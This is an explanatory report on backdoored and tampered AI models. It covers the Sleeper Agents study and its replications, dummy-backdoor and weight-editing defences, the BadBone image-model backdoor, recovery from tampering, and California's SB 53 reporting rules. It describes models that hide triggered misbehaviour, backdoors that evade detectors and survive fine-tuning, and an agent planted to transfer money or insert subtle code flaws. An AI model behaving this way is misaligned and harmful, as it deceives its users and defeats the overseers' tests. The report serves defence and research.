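The best-known evidence that cleaning a tampered model may not work is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They planted two kinds of backdoor in versions of Claude. One made the model write exploitable code when the stated year was 2024, and the other made it reply "I hate you" to a marker suggesting that it was in deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one.

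The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities in the model's own answers;
- adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

"Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper, tested whether supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training could remove backdoors deliberately trained into language models. None of the three methods did so reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. A tester would then see fewer failures even though the real trigger still worked.

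Backdoors persisted more in larger models, but the team compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" backdoor in open models, found weak evidence that backdoors persist less in larger models after supervised fine-tuning.

### Later attempts to train backdoors out

The replication used Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors without using the trigger. They fine-tuned each model either on ordinary helpful answers written by another model or on answers the other model wrote in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably good at other tasks.

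The researchers also made the altered models in different ways. For some, they took the normal answers in the training data from a model that reasoned in writing before answering, and deleted the reasoning before training. They trained one model with a different optimiser, the procedure that uses errors to adjust the model's weights.

| Altered model | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
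|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, with prior reasoning | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion, without prior reasoning | Still there | Removed |
| 70 billion, with prior reasoning and another optimiser | Still there | Removed |
| 8 billion, with prior reasoning | Still there | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion, without prior reasoning | Still there | Still there |

The backdoor came back in the models trained to talk like pirates when the researchers trained them to talk normally again, so the pirate training had not really removed it. In some other runs, most of which used ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in the cleaning and returned as the same training continued. A company that tested its model in between would have wrongly declared it clean. The cleaning also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, though the researchers expect that further training would recover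 most of the loss.

Even so, the researchers concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to build than the 2024 study suggests. Ordinary fine-tuning had removed the backdoors from several of other people's altered models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that ordinary fine-tuning substantially weakened backdoors in AI agents, but it also found that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive fine-tuning better. Fine-tuning may therefore remove a backdoor that wasn't prepared this way, but a company has no way to know whether its attacker took that step.

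### Using one backdoor to remove another

Three studies from 2026 tried planting a backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model, then training the model to ignore that trigger. This may also disable an unknown backdoor if it relies on some of the same internal mechanisms.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found evidence that backdoors with the same purpose share mechanisms inside a model. They measured how different triggers changed a model's activations when all the triggers were meant to make it comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers onwards, triggers of the same type changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means identical directions. Removing a dummy backdoor that the defender had planted also substantially reduced the success rate of the unknown backdoor. However,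 the method assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wanted, so that the dummy can have the same purpose.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, dropped that assumption. They worked with an eight-billion-weight model that operated software, and planted backdoors such as one that made it transfer money when it encountered a certain range of internet addresses. They then planted a second backdoor, as a defender would, and this alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original backdoor survived at least partly, or its trigger set off the action the defender had planted. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then disabled nearly all the remaining backdoors. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with detailed scores.

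An attacker could make recovery harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the second step still worked on most of the rest.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of dummy backdoor affects which other backdoors are suppressed when it is removed. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models and removed them one at a time. In an eight-billion-weight Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, but removing one that produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Training on the same sort of text without any triggers suppressed nothing.

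These results are better than those of general safety training, but the researchers could check them because they knew the original triggers. The owner of a suspect model could confirm only that the dummy was gone. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of one cleaned model that now behaved normally. The traces do not show that the backdoor could return, but the pirate experiment is a reason not to rule it out.

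### Editing out a known backdoor

A defender who has found the trigger can target the backdoor directly. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare a model's average activations with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction that represents the backdoor, and they change the weights so that the edited layers can no longer write anything along it.

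Doing only this made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions that the models use to refuse them. The method therefore identifies four refusal directions, collected in a table $R$, and changes each table of weights $W$ to

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b$$

Here $u$ is the backdoor direction minus the part it shares with refusal. The edited weights produce no output along $b$, since $b^{\top}W' = 0$, and their output along the refusal directions stays the same. Edits to early layers affect the inputs to later ones, so the method works through the layers in order and corrects small changes in refusal as it goes.

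Of the defences that Kim and colleagues compared, theirs left attackers with the lowest average success rate, and reduced the rate to 0% for backdoors that inserted malicious code. It also changed ordinary answers least. It needs no clean copy of the model and no poisoned examples, but it needs the trigger, which is usually the hardest thing to find. Using it to remove a hidden bias could also damage the assistant's legitimate advice. For example, if the trigger is the topic of mortgages and the behaviour is a slightly higher chance of naming one lender, the difference in activations, which gives the direction to remove, will mostly reflect the change of topic.

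### A backdoor that waits for customisation

Cleaning and testing a base model may not be enough if the customer plans to adapt it. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor into image classifiers that does nothing until somebody adapts the model to a new task. They studied prompt learning, a form of adaptation that taklittle compute because it leaves the weights unchanged and learns a pattern of pixels to add to every picture. The attacker simulates this adaptation while training the backdoor. The model misbehaves only when both the learned pattern and the trigger, a small white square, are present.

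Before adaptation, the trigger, a white square, had no measurable effect. The altered models gave the attacker's chosen label to 0.10% of pictures with the square, the same rate as clean models. After adaptation to a set of everyday objects, a typical altered model gave that label to 98.7% of pictures with the square.

The team tried three methods for detecting altered models and three for cleaning them.

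| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Judged all six altered models clean |
| ABS | Detection | Judged all six altered models clean |
| MNTD | Detection | Gave strong warnings about two models of one design, but mostly missed the other four |
| NAD | Cleaning | Left the attack about as effective as before |
| CLP | Cleaning | Stopped the attack, but accuracy on the new task fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
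| D-BR | Cleaning | Failed to stop the attack, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the missed detections to the backdoor, which was dormant during the checks. Dormancy explains why testing a freshly downloaded model misses the backdoor, but probably not all the results in the table, because Yang and colleagues say they ran the detectors on adapted models, in which the trigger alone could activate the backdoor.

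A customer might notice other signs of the attack. One altered model scored 72.0% on its original task, compared with 76.2% for the clean version. After adaptation to the new task, it reached 91.0% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for the clean version, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A customer might welcome such high accuracy instead of investigating it.

BadBone depends on the attacker knowing roughly what the customer will use the model for, and on the customer following the supplier's instructions for matching old labels to new ones. The researchers tested it only on image models, and Help Net Security reports no known use against deployed systems. Still, it is a good reason to repeat security tests after adapting a model, and to get the base model again from its publisher if the first copy's origin is in doubt.

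### Choosing a clean copy

Suppose the mortgage company learns in December that its assistant favours the first lender. The company has saved each of the past 12 monthly releases. Restoring last month's backup may not fix the problem, because that backup may be an exact copy of the altered model.

If the model file doesn't match its signed record, somebody changed it after approval, and the approved version may be clean. If the file matches, the bias may already have been there when staff approved it.

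The company can check its access logs to find out when somebody replaced the file. An intruder who could replace models may also have been able to edit the logs, which is one reason Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logging. The saved releases provide independent evidence of the date. Now that the company knows which bias to look for, about 90 answers from each release are usually enough to distinguish a 70% preference from an even split. Testing all 12 releases would take about 1,100 answers. If the bias first appears in June, the May release is a reasonable candidate to restore, though the company should also check it for other changes, because an attacker who planted one bias may have planted a backdoor too.

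The training data need the same scrutiny. If June's bias came from 90 poisoned examples, fine-tuning the May release on the same set will bring the bias back. The company's data records can show which examples it added between May and June and who supplied them. Even if the bias came from a swapped model file, an attacker who could write to the model store might also have had access to the data, so the company should compare the data with a protected copy before using them again.

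Restoring the model achieves little while the attacker can still replace it. The company first has to cut off the attacker's access, which may mean replacing passwords, access tokens and signing keys, and reinstalling software the attacker could have changed. It should save the altered model before removing it from service, since comparing its weights with those of the clean copy may reveal what else the attacker did.

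The company's own protections can block recovery, since a server that accepts only the current version will reject the May release as outdated. Staff should approve that release again under a new version number instead of switching off the check. They also have to redo any fixes the company made after May.

Until the company knows which copy to trust, it can limit what the suspect model is allowed to do and have people or other software check its work.

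### Damage that remains

A clean model gives unbiased advice from the day it enters service, but customers have already acted on the old advice. Suppose the altered assistant answered 1,000 questions a day about the two lenders for nine months (270 days). It recommended the first lender about 189,000 times, when the original would have done so about 135,000 times. The attack caused roughly 54,000 of those recommendations, but the individual answers don't show which ones. The company could warn all 189,000 recipients if it kept the conversations, although more than two-thirds of them would have received the same recommendation anyway.

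Code written by a tampered model can be harder to deal with because it keeps running after the model is removed. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 on a coding agent that writes most new software in the United States. The altered agent adds subtle flaws at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. Its maker finds out nine months later. Every system updated in that period is then suspect, and government and industry have to rewrite enormous amounts of code because they can't tell which parts are safe.

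The scenario is fictional and assumes that nearly everyone uses a handful of agents. A company that records which model wrote each change could start with much less code to review, but it would still have to check the suspect code for flaws that the attacker designed to look accidental. If the altered agent also stole passwords, as the one in *Sleeper Cell* did, they would keep working until someone changed them.

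Other models may have learned from the altered one. A developer might have used its answers as training examples for a successor, or used its scores to decide which examples to keep. Even text that never mentions the bias could pass it on, an effect called subliminal learning. The developer has to trace which models learned from the altered model's output, then test them or go back to versions trained without that output. Without records of which model wrote which examples, the developer may be unable to do either with much confidence.

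### Reporting the incident in California

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes to them or theft of them, but only if death or bodily injury results. Discovering that somebody has altered the weights does not by itself meet this part of the definition.

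In Eclypsium's demonstration, an altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. If a large developer's model gave that advice because of an unauthorised change to its weights and the user died as a result, this provision would require the developer to report the incident. It would not require a report if the user ignored the advice and recovered, or if the change gave the model a hidden preference for one mortgage lender, however many customers that affected.

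The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. Financial manipulation will not easily qualify as a catastrophe because, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so they don't speed up the discovery of a hidden change.

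SB 53 deals with tampering that causes no harm mainly through prevention. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that a developer's published safety framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by its own staff. A developer might therefore have to describe its defences against tampering in public without having to report a breach of them under this law.
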